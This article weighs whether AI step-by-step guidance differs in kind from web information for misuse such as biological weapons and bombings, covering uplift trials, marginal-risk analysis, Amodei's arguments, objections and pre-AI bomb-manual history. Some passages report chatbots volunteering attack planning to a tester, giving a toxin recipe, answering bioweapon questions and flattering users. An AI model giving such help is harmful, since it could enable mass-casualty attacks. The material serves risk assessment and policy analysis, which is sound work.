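# AI step-by-step guidance compared with information on the internet

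## Information, guidance and how the two are compared

People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence disagree about whether step-by-step guidance from an AI system differs in kind from information on the internet. The disagreement covers both chatbots such as ChatGPT and the more autonomous systems that developers build on the same models, when people use them to cause harm, such as by making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some argue that a book or website leaves most of the work to the reader, whereas an AI system fits its answers to one person's situation and may help that person obtain materials and carry out a procedure. Others argue that most of the information was already public, and that the arrival of the internet changed access to it as much as AI does. The question matters because developers decide whether and how to release a model partly by estimating how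 much it adds to the tools people already have.

### From wanting a result to getting it

If a boiler stops heating water, a householder with no training in plumbing has to go through six stages to fix it: find information about the fault, select what is relevant and correct, adapt it to that particular boiler, obtain the materials, carry out the repair, and correct whatever goes wrong along the way.

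A printed manual lists faults for a range of models, and the householder has to match one of them to a noise in the cupboard. A search engine is much faster, but choosing what to follow is somewhat harder because it returns twenty pages, some of which contradict each other. With a chatbot, the householder can type in the model number and error code, get an ordered list of steps, report that a nut will not turn, and get a revised step. The householder still buys the part and does the repair. An AI agent, which can use tools to take actions as well as answer questions, can also order the part.

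| Stage | Manual | Search engine | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | User | Mostly the system | System | System |
| Selecting it | User | User, with help from the ranking | Mostly the system | Mostly the system |
| Adapting it | User | User | System, from the user's reports | System, from the user's reports |
| Obtaining materials | User | User, who can look up suppliers | User, with advice | System, if it can place orders |
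| Carrying out the procedure | User | User | User | User for work by hand, system for work on a computer |
| Correcting errors | User | User, by searching again | Shared | Shared |

These entries describe each technology when it works well. A chatbot that describes a valve that does not exist leaves the householder worse off than the manual did, and a householder who does not recognise the mistake cannot report it. The repair also requires tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how tight a fitting should feel.

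Passive access is access to material that the user must find, select, understand and apply without help from the source. Guided assistance is help that fits the user's situation, comes in ordered steps and changes as the user reports back. This distinction only partly matches the one between the web and AI. A plumber who answers questions on a web forum gives guided assistance, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same general article offers little more than passive access.

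A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, though some definitions are broader. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical capability, which counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. In the boiler case, that would mean someone who had already done some plumbing. Safeguards are measures that make an AI system refuse or block harmful requests. Researchers can test what a model could contribute by switching its safeguards off, or what an ordinary user would get by leaving them on.

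Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with a baseline, usually the internet without AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely organisations use the term: the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, Britain's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Uplift in that last sense doesn't measure what people can do with a search engine.

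### Four meanings of "different in kind"

Someone who calls AI guidance different in kind may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

The strongest claim is that the system supplies content that no search would yield. Supporting it would require giving skilled searchers plenty of time to look for the same content and showing that they failed. Demonstrating that a model produces accurate and dangerous text is not enough. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of language models that generate correct information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, when the same information is on the internet. However, every fact in the householder's repair plan may be somewhere on the web even though no page puts them in that order for that boiler. Whether the plan counts as new content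 depends on whether one counts facts or arrangements of facts, and the two sides of the dispute often count differently.

A different claim is that AI removes a stage that used to stop most people. Testing it requires evidence of where people without AI get stuck, and of whether similar people with AI get past that point and finish. Suppose that 80% of householders can work out what to do and that 10% of those can then do it by hand, so 8% succeed overall. Perfect instructions would raise the total only to 10%, if the additional people who knew what to do were as handy as the rest. Help that instead raised success at the practical stage from 10% to 50% would raise the total to 40%. Where people get stuck therefore matters as much as the quality of the help. Kapoor and colleagues caution that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks.

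Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, offer a formal version of this claim. They measure uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI),

so that U = 1 means no gain and U = 5 means a fivefold one. If people without AI never succeed, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a new capability, a sign that the system has crossed "a qualitative boundary". The idea is sound, but a zero is hard to establish. If one householder in ten could really do the repair unaided, a test group of 20 would still contain no successes about 12% of the time, and the flag would go up for what is in truth a change of degree.

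Guidance can also mean that the system does the user's work itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an experiment with three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. If the AI alone does as well as the pair, the person is only passing on its output. If the pair does better than either alone, the person's judgement still contributes to the result. This design suits work done on a computer, but for a boiler repair it can cover only the diagnosis and the order for the part, because the AI cannot do the physical work.

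The most modest claim is that AI guidance is only a very large change in degree. Evidence for it would be a large measured uplift across many tasks and many sorts of people. A comparison with the internet would also need an estimate of how much the internet added to what libraries already offered. The claim need not be a concession, though people sometimes treat it as one. If ten times as many people can complete a dangerous task, those responsible for preventing it face much the same problem whether the change is called one of degree or of kind.

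### The marginal risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to the risk that exists without it. The word carries no suggestion that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues worked out how to analyse it for a narrower debate, over whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Publication lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it where the developer cannot watch. They asked how much such open models add to misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search, and the procedure they drew up, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, transfers easily to a chatbot set beside the web. It has six steps:

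1. Identify the threat: which misuse, by whom, with what resources and in what manner.
2. Establish the risk that already exists without the technology.
3. Establish the defences that already exist, whether technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The technology may duplicate what people could already do, or existing defences may deal with it, or neither may be true.
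5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders had both long had tools for this, and defenders could find and patch the same flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They made this judgement in February 2024 and assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, so it may not hold for later models.

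The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had done this with Photoshop for years, so the existing risk was far from zero. But once someone adapted an open image model to a particular victim, people with no skill in image editing could now use it on an ordinary laptop or phone. Incidents had already followed, and good defences were hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. The result bears on the wider dispute because AI had reduced the skill needed to make something that people could already make.

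Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They point out that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models raise the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

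### Why a comparison needs a control group

The fourth step requires evidence of a difference, which means measuring two groups. If 100 householders try to repair a boiler with a chatbot and 15 succeed, the result doesn't show whether the chatbot helped, because some of the 15 might have managed with a search engine. A control group of similar people has to attempt the same repair in the same time with the baseline resources. Researchers have to assign people to the groups at random. If people choose for themselves, the keener ones may pick the chatbot and do better for reasons unrelated to it. Researchers have run trials of this kind on laboratory work and other tasks.

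If 5 of the 100 people in the control group succeed, and 15% of the people given AI guidance do, the success rate is three times as high, or ten percentage points higher. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer can choose the one that sounds more alarming or more reassuring. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also threefold, but it means two more successes per 1,000 people who try, while a rise from 5% to 15% means 100 more. A rise from 50% to 60% also adds 100 successes per 1,000, but the ratio is only 1.2.

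Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks scored in different ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours the absolute difference for judging risk, because a 5% rise in heart attacks would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attacks. The absolute difference is the better guide to how much harm to expect. A reader who has the two underlying rates can calculate either measure.

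Samples of this size also leave much uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference and from about 1.1 to 8 for the ratio. Methodologists disagree on how much uncertainty to accept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference, below 0.005 before anyone claims a new causal effect. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional 0.05 and want studies large enough to miss a dangerous effect at most one time in twenty, because in this field a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. The boiler result, with a p-value of about 0.02, would count as a finding under the 0.05 threshold but as at most suggestive under the 0.005 threshold.

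Control groups are hard to run in practice. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had conducted uplift studies. The interviewees reported that control groups vary widely, with some given basic internet search and others given human experts or different software. Participants in the control group can also cheat by using a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the drug elsewhere. Even honest participants may use AI by accident, because search engines increasingly have it built in, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. If AI helps the control group, the measured uplift will be too small.

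Inexperience with chatbots can also lower the uplift a trial measures. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning how. Expectations can raise the measured uplift, because participants know whether they have the AI and those who have it may try harder. A task also covers only one route to a goal, so finding no uplift on it doesn't show whether AI would help with other routes.

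The safest way to report such a trial is to state who took part, what was compared, what was measured, over what period, and how uncertain and how general the result is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supplies a template sentence for this. For the invented boiler trial, it would read roughly: "Among untrained householders, access to this chatbot raised the repair completion rate by ten percentage points (95% interval 2 to 18) compared with a search engine, over one afternoon, and any claim about other people or other repairs needs further evidence."

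The choice of baseline can determine the result before anyone collects data. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), other companies' policies let them relax their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

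Suppose the success rate is 5% before any AI model is released, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but by the fifth the rate has risen to 15%. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds to basing decisions on the model-by-model comparison, arguing that the fact that everyone else is doing something is a poor excuse when other people's lives are at risk. For the dispute about AI and the internet, the appropriate baseline is the web without AI, because a comparison with last year's chatbot doesn't show how much AI adds to what the web already provides.

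## The argument that step-by-step guidance is different in kind

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) makes one of the fullest arguments that AI guidance removes a barrier that books and websites left in place. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude chatbots, so he has competing interests in the answer. The company benefits when people think its products are powerful, but it also pays for safeguards. Amodei writes that classifiers, the programs that detect and block weapons-related answers, account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He writes mostly about biological weapons, which worry him most, but applies the same reasoning to any field in which causing great destruction now takes great skill.

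### Motive, ability and effort

Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction requires both a motive and the ability to act on it. A disturbed loner may want to kill a great many people, he writes, but probably can't release a plague. The premise is hard to dispute, provided that ability includes materials and somewhere to work unobserved as well as knowledge.

He then claims that the same person rarely has both the motive and the ability. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives some support for this, noting that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei also suggests that motive and ability may be negatively correlated, because someone who could make such a weapon probably has a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. He acknowledges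 exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, as well as evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He answers that if only skilled people can carry out an attack, those who succeed will be skilled, even if skilled people are less likely than others to want to attack.

The argument would hold even if Amodei were wrong about the correlation between ability and motive, because the ability is rare. In a hypothetical population of 100 million, 1% have the ability and one person in 10,000 has the motive, whether able or not. A hundred people have both. If everyone gained the ability, the number would rise a hundredfold, to 10,000. If able people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the number would rise from 10 to about 9,900.

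Nobody knows how many people have the skills and facilities to misuse a viral genome. Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives two estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists, removed those without the skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a specialist, started with a larger group and arrived at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

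Some recent evidence doesn't fit well with Amodei's focus on unskilled people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Such research can have peaceful purposes, so the cases are weak evidence of motive, but the users already had much of the ability. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about skilled people than about novices. Amodei does mention that AI could help experts do more harm, but that danger doesn't depend on AI bringing motive and ability together.

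Amodei argues that the skill and effort required have kept people who want to cause harm from doing so. Effort alone can be a barrier. Plenty of people are bright enough to learn a trade but never do, because it takes years. Even when all the information is freely available, someone has to sort through it and start again after each failure, perhaps for months, with no assurance that any of it will work. Someone whose grievance fades within two weeks won't persist that long. The loner in Amodei's argument "lacks the discipline or skill" to act, and he might lack only the discipline.

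A senior member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained in virology and tried to produce biological weapons. He failed, though not for lack of effort. Amodei takes this as a sign of how much expertise and how many resources were needed, but we can't tell from this case whether better advice would have let the cult succeed.

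### Help that lasts for weeks

The argument therefore depends on whether interactive help can supply what such people lack. Amodei worries that an AI system could walk someone of average ability through a process that might otherwise go wrong, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer, though probably over weeks or months. He says his concern is not "merely fixed or static knowledge", so he isn't much troubled when somebody tricks a model into revealing a single fact. Anthropic's classifiers aim to stop a long run of specific advice about obscure steps.

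Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) draws the same contrast with the web, where there is a lot of contradictory material and a site "cannot provide real-time assistance" to someone who gets stuck. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that he saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get everything synthesised and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

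The comparison with tech support suits some kinds of work but is doubtful for others. Computers report many of their own faults, and a failed attempt often wastes only a few minutes, but a cell culture that dies overnight produces no error message. In Semafor's 2023 article *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, the biosecurity scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that tacit knowledge is especially important in biology because the raw material is fragile, and that AI can't replicate the wisdom people gain by working in a laboratory. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* likewise traces laboratory skill to hands-on mentorship, which reading can't replace. Götting has come to doubt part of this. He suspects that people call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. That may be true of working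 out why an experiment failed, but not of learning to handle a pipette.

Novices may also get less from the help than experts do. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had specialists probe Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices, because they flattered the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. Newer models may do better. Amodei's estimate is more cautious than his argument. He thinks models without safeguards are probably nearing the point where they could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. Such a person has far more technical training than the average loner, but this would still enormously increase the number of people with the ability.

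Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can also give advice the user never requested. An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times, in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), that the chatbot had planned an attack with him one evening in the summer of 2025, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. He asked the newspaper to withhold the specifics, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

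To look something up, a person has to know that there is something to look up. Novices often don't know what they are missing, so a system that raises the next problem unprompted does work that even a very good search engine leaves to the user. Relman's account is good evidence that this can happen, since few people would be harder to surprise on the subject. It is weaker evidence about novices, because his expertise shaped the conversation and he could tell a sound suggestion from one that was only plausible. He also describes a single test, with no comparison group, of a product that outsiders can't identify or examine.

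Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, made a related point to The New York Times about a different conversation, in which Claude gave another scientist a recipe for a toxin. She said that producing plausible text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. Sceptics say something similar about AI guidance in general, but her point doesn't contradict Amodei, who doesn't treat one alarming answer as the danger either.

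### A task with five steps

Some arithmetic shows why small amounts of help might matter, and when they wouldn't. Suppose that a task has five steps, that all five are necessary, and that a person without help has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing the whole task is

P = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

If guidance raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from about 3.1% (0.5⁵) to about 16.8% (0.7⁵). Each step becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the whole task becomes about 5.4 times as likely (1.4⁵).

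Now suppose one step depends on manual skill or a hard-to-get material, and its success rate stays at 5% whatever advice the person receives. The chance of completing all five steps is then 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3%, without guidance and 0.7⁴ × 0.05, or about 1.2%, with it.

| Case | Without guidance | With guidance | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance helps with all five steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 | 137 |
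| One step stays at 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.8 | 9 |

The hard step barely lowers the ratio, but it cuts the number of extra successes by more than nine-tenths. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In a chain of five equal steps, guidance could triple the overall chance of success by raising the chance at each step from 50% to only about 62%, though a tripled chance can still be very small.

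*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, bases its argument on the hard step. Its "blocker principle" is that anyone who wants to restrict AI models over biological weapons should show that lack of information is a significant obstacle to making them. If another obstacle accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty, AI can remove only the remaining 0.1%. The post compares nuclear weapons, for which controlling refined uranium makes more sense than censoring textbooks on atomic physics. The table supports this argument on the number of successes, but only while the hard step stays hard. If a later system raised the chance of success at that step from 5% to 50%, perhaps by finding a way to avoid it, the total with guidance would go from 1.2% to 12%, because the help with the other four steps would already be in place.

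The example assumes that the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one does not make succeeding at the next any more likely. This is rarely true of real people. If half of them could do every step and the other half could do none, each step would still have a success rate of 50%, but half of all attempts at the whole task would succeed. Raising the rate to 70% would then multiply success by only 1.4. The example also allows only one try at each step. A second try would raise a 50% chance to 75% and the chance of completing the whole task to 23.7%, which is more than the guidance achieves. The example further assumes that the advice never does damage, that nobody gives up, and that nobody else notices and intervenes. The 50%, 70% and 5% figures are all invented.

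### The objection that the information is already public

The oldest reply to Amodei is that a chatbot repeats what anyone can look up. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accept that chatbots may make it easier for non-experts to find knowledge with harmful uses, but add that "much, if not all" of it is already available to anyone with above-average search skills. *Propaganda or Science* turns the objection into a test called the principle of substitution. Under this test, an AI system adds nothing to the danger if people can switch to another source with "only a little inconvenience".

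The post then applies the test to the research that policy papers were citing in 2023, and much of its criticism is fair. In the experiment those papers cited most, groups of students without graduate training in science used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them a good deal of relevant information. As the post says, the experiment had no baseline because no group tried the same thing with a search engine. A later paper by some of the same researchers also lacked a search-only group. The researchers replied that AI simplifies the information and saves people from combing through many pages, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." They said they weren't claiming the information was unobtainable elsewhere.

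*Propaganda or Science* answers with a parody. It imagines that Google's search technology wasn't invented until 2020, and rewrites the researchers' reply as a warning about search engines, which also save people from combing through printed journals. Few readers would conclude that governments should outlaw search. The parody shows that ease can't justify restrictions without some measure of how much easier the task becomes and for whom, but it doesn't show that ease makes no difference. Whether search engines made such harm more common is a historical question.

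The objection has its own weaknesses. The post describes finding most of the alarming information from the student experiment with a handful of Google searches, but those searches came after reading the experiment, which showed what to search for. A novice doesn't have that advantage. The objection also assumes "above-average search skills", which about half the population lacks. A more basic problem is that the principle of substitution treats inconvenience as trivial. If the effort required is part of what has kept people with a motive to do harm from gaining the ability, then showing that every fact is somewhere on the web doesn't show that AI leaves that protection intact. The objection weakens the claim that AI supplies new content, but it has much less force against the claim that AI removes a stage at which most people used to give up.

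Amodei replies that Google could never provide everything necessary, an argument that doesn't rely on that distinction. He says genomes are freely available, but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. He adds that by the end of 2023, language models were "clearly" providing information beyond what Google could give for some steps.

This is a stronger claim than his argument needs, and he gives little public evidence for it. For obvious reasons he doesn't identify the steps, so outsiders can't search for them. In 2023 he told the US Senate that AI systems could fill in some of the missing steps, though "incompletely and unreliably", and Anthropic judged in a blog post that year that the advantage over internet access alone was real but probably small. *Propaganda or Science* quotes both statements and objects that Anthropic published none of the underlying data.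 Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people made with language models and those they made with the internet alone, but argues that models had improved a great deal by mid-2025. It is also unclear where the extra information would come from, since models learn about biology largely from papers, books and online discussions. They could still recall a remark that no ordinary search would turn up, or combine scattered facts into something that no page contains, though the combination is new information only if a new arrangement of known facts counts.

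Lentzos and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on what information is public. Living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage, they write, so anyone developing a biological weapon faces a long process of trial and error, and the skill to get through it is a greater barrier than obtaining the material. Amodei would agree about the trial and error, but he expects a patient adviser to help with it. They disagree over how much of that skill a conversation can teach, which can be tested in laboratory trials but not by arguing about what Google contains.

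### Whether anyone would persist

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that bad actors might not use the help even if it worked. Many are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack could well infect the attacker, can't easily target particular people, and doesn't match the military fantasies many violent people have. Months of work, even with an AI system guiding every stage, may also take more patience than most of them have.

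He nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change for no clear reason. He notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, with no change in technology to explain it. Ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of September 11, 2001, have put great time and effort into their attacks. An extremely rare motive has to turn up only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over millions of people and several years.

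Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news article, reports that *The Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of users around the world had asked AI models about biological weapons. Herald Business's *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that experts who reviewed ChatGPT conversations for the *Journal* judged some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. But a question takes only a minute to type and can come from curiosity, so it is very little evidence of who would still be working on the problem six months later.

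How much patience matters depends partly on whether AI shortens the work. Suppose that 60% of the people who start a six-month project give up each month, so only about 0.4% finish. If guidance cuts the project to three months, 6.4% finish, or sixteen times as many. Among patient people, of whom 10% give up each month, the same cut raises the share who finish only from 53% to 73%. So the impatience that Amodei's objection relies on would also make a faster route most dangerous. However, AI may not offer a faster route, because it can shorten months of reading but not the time cells take to grow.

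The practitioners Olvera interviewed give another reason, unrelated to patience. People who want to cause harm weigh costs and benefits, she writes, and for almost any purpose a simpler weapon is cheaper, quicker and easier to control than a biological one. AI makes simpler attacks easier too, so she thinks it doesn't yet change the choice much. But the five-step example suggests that equal help at every step raises a longer task's chance of success by a larger factor. At 50% per step, a one-step task is sixteen times as likely to succeed as the five-step task, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. If guidance raises every step to 70%, the one-step task is only about four times as likely to succeed. It is still the better choice for anyone who just wants to succeed, but someone set on killing as many people as possible might choose differently.

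The number of serious attempts then matters as much as the chance that each one works. In the version of the task with one hard step, guidance raises each person's chance of success from 0.3% to 1.2%. The chance that at least one person succeeds rises from about 1.6% to 5.9% if five people try, and from about 27% to 70% if a hundred try. Past attacks are a poor guide to how many would try. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, while The New York Times counts a few dozen, mostly small, since 1970. Batalis said that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge has been stopping people at all.

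## Manuals and the web before AI

Biological attacks are too rare to show whether easier access to information makes them more likely, but bombings may be common enough. Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, writes in *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’*, a study of online training, that bombings make up about half of all terrorist attacks worldwide. Bomb-making instructions were in print long before they appeared on the web, and several researchers have studied what happened after they did. Their findings bear on a reply to Amodei that accepts much of what he says about AI but holds that the internet changed access just as much.

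### How much the internet changed

In 1980, someone who wanted such instructions had to know which book to look for, then order it by post or find a library that held it. The internet made copies almost free, and search engines let people find instructions without knowing a title. Video came later and could show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. On forums, a beginner could ask strangers a question, try what they suggested and come back if it failed. This was guided assistance, so the web was never wholly passive. It had already taken over a good part of the finding, selecting and adapting of information that chatbots may now do.

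Gabriel Weimann, who studies terrorists' use of the internet, wrote in 2006 that it had become an "online terrorism university". Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, quotes the phrase but argues for a more modest view. Jonathan Hall KC, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, emphasises speed and anonymity. LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism* explains that a terrorist once had to meet someone and prove that he wasn't an informant. Now, Hall said, "I can go online and I can get this thing straight away".

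Neither man claims that the internet changed access as much as AI has. Weimann was writing long before ChatGPT. Hall was discussing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and went on to say how good AI is at gathering and explaining information, so he may well think both changes are large. Showing that they are equally large would require some measure of what the internet added to print.

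### The Justice Department's study

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked the attorney general to find out how easily the public could get instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction, and how much criminals had used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and the department noted that manuals written for soldiers, farmers and engineers were just as useful. One website offered more than 110 texts.

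Criminals had been learning from print for years before the internet. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about another bomber's crimes. Investigators of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing found manuals copied from books on sale in the United States. The internet made instructions cheaper and quicker to get, but determined people could already find them.

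The department also looked at newsgroups, the discussion boards of the time. In August 1996 one user asked for a recipe and got a detailed answer the next day. Another complained that he had nearly injured himself following an earlier post, and someone replied that he should stop snivelling. Users could converse on newsgroups, but the second user got no help working out what had gone wrong. Amodei expects a patient adviser to matter most for that kind of troubleshooting.

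Evidence that online instructions contributed to crimes was thinner. Federal investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 recovered literature that suspects had taken from the internet. Owning a manual doesn't prove that someone used it, though the department thought it was often strong circumstantial evidence. In 1996, two boys aged 11 and 14 burned themselves badly while following instructions they had found online. They seem to have been experimenting, and the department warned that easy access could lead to more such injuries.

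Nuclear weapons show how little instructions can matter on their own. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Around half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers, but as far as the department knew, nobody had built a working device from published information. This fits the point about refined uranium in *Propaganda or Science*. Most of what goes into a conventional bomb is far easier to get than refined uranium, so the same reassurance doesn't apply to conventional bombs.

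### What the bombing figures can show

An FBI survey found that bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The department cited the survey but said it had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, came from the spread of instructions. FBI figures reprinted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cover the last part of that period and 1995.

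| Year | Bombings, fire bombings and attempts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,582 | 27 |
| 1991 | 2,499 | 29 |
| 1992 | 2,989 | 26 |
| 1993 | 2,980 | 49 |
| 1994 | 3,163 | 31 |
| 1995 | 2,577 | 193 |

The web probably didn't cause the rise in incidents in the early 1990s. The number of incidents doubled between 1990 and 1994, but almost nine-tenths of that increase had happened by 1992, when few American homes were online. The number fell by 19% in 1995, as the web was becoming popular.

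The 34 cases with internet literature are also a small fraction of these totals. The FBI counted 15,790 incidents in the six years shown, so even if all 34 cases had happened in those years, they would be only about one in 460. The true share must be higher, because investigators can recover literature only when they have a suspect and something to search, and a person can read instructions without keeping them. The agencies may also have counted incidents differently.

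Deaths are a poor measure of whether bombers became more skilled. The 1995 total includes 168 people killed in the Oklahoma City bombing. Without that attack, the total would have been 25, the lowest in the table, and bombers would appear to have become slightly less deadly instead of far more so. Stenersen writes that Timothy McVeigh, who built the bomb, reportedly took ideas from right-wing literature, including a novel, and experimented on an abandoned farm.

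The series stops too early to test the web's effect properly, and even a longer one would be hard to interpret because policing, controls on materials and people's motives all changed while the web spread. If the web had doubled the number of people able to make a bomb while better policing halved each one's chance of success, the number of bombings would have stayed the same, and online instructions would have appeared to make no difference. The totals also mix vandalism with terrorism and leave out people who gave up before they had anything to detonate, whom better guidance might help most.

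Court files and interviews can show where attackers learned what they knew. This evidence doesn't establish how many attacks the internet caused, but it helps show whether online instructions were enough.

### What people learned online

In a 2008 study, Stenersen found that Al-Qaeda sympathisers used the internet more as a library, which they stocked for each other, than as a "virtual training camp". One popular collection contained about 300 Arabic documents and some 10,000 pages, and its home page had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. By January 2007 she had also found 27 instruction videos that militants and their supporters had made or adapted.

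Beginners got less from this material than its volume suggests. Some of the manuals were wrong because their compilers couldn't judge their sources, and beginners couldn't tell which ones were reliable. A forum member complained that one video "does not explain a thing" and was meant for people with advanced skills. The self-appointed experts who answered questions seldom seemed to have practical experience. These experts also knew that intelligence services were reading the forums, and one instructor said he would cover only what the authorities had known for more than 20 years.

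Stenersen cites research by Petter Nesser, who examined how jihadist cells in Europe had trained since the late 1990s. With one possible exception, he found no cell that had developed its abilities purely online, despite the large amount of training material available there. Most still wanted training in person, even though travelling for it could expose them to the security services.

Her later study follows the closest thing to a chatbot tutor that the web had produced. In April 2011 a user of a jihadist forum opened a course on explosives for beginners, and for a month he posted lessons, set homework and answered questions in public and in private messages. By November the thread had more than 19,000 views, but only 58 people had posted during the month of teaching, nine of them more than ten times. Six submitted answers to the exam. A view can come from a curious visitor, a researcher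 or the same person returning, so we can't tell from these figures what share of readers were serious.

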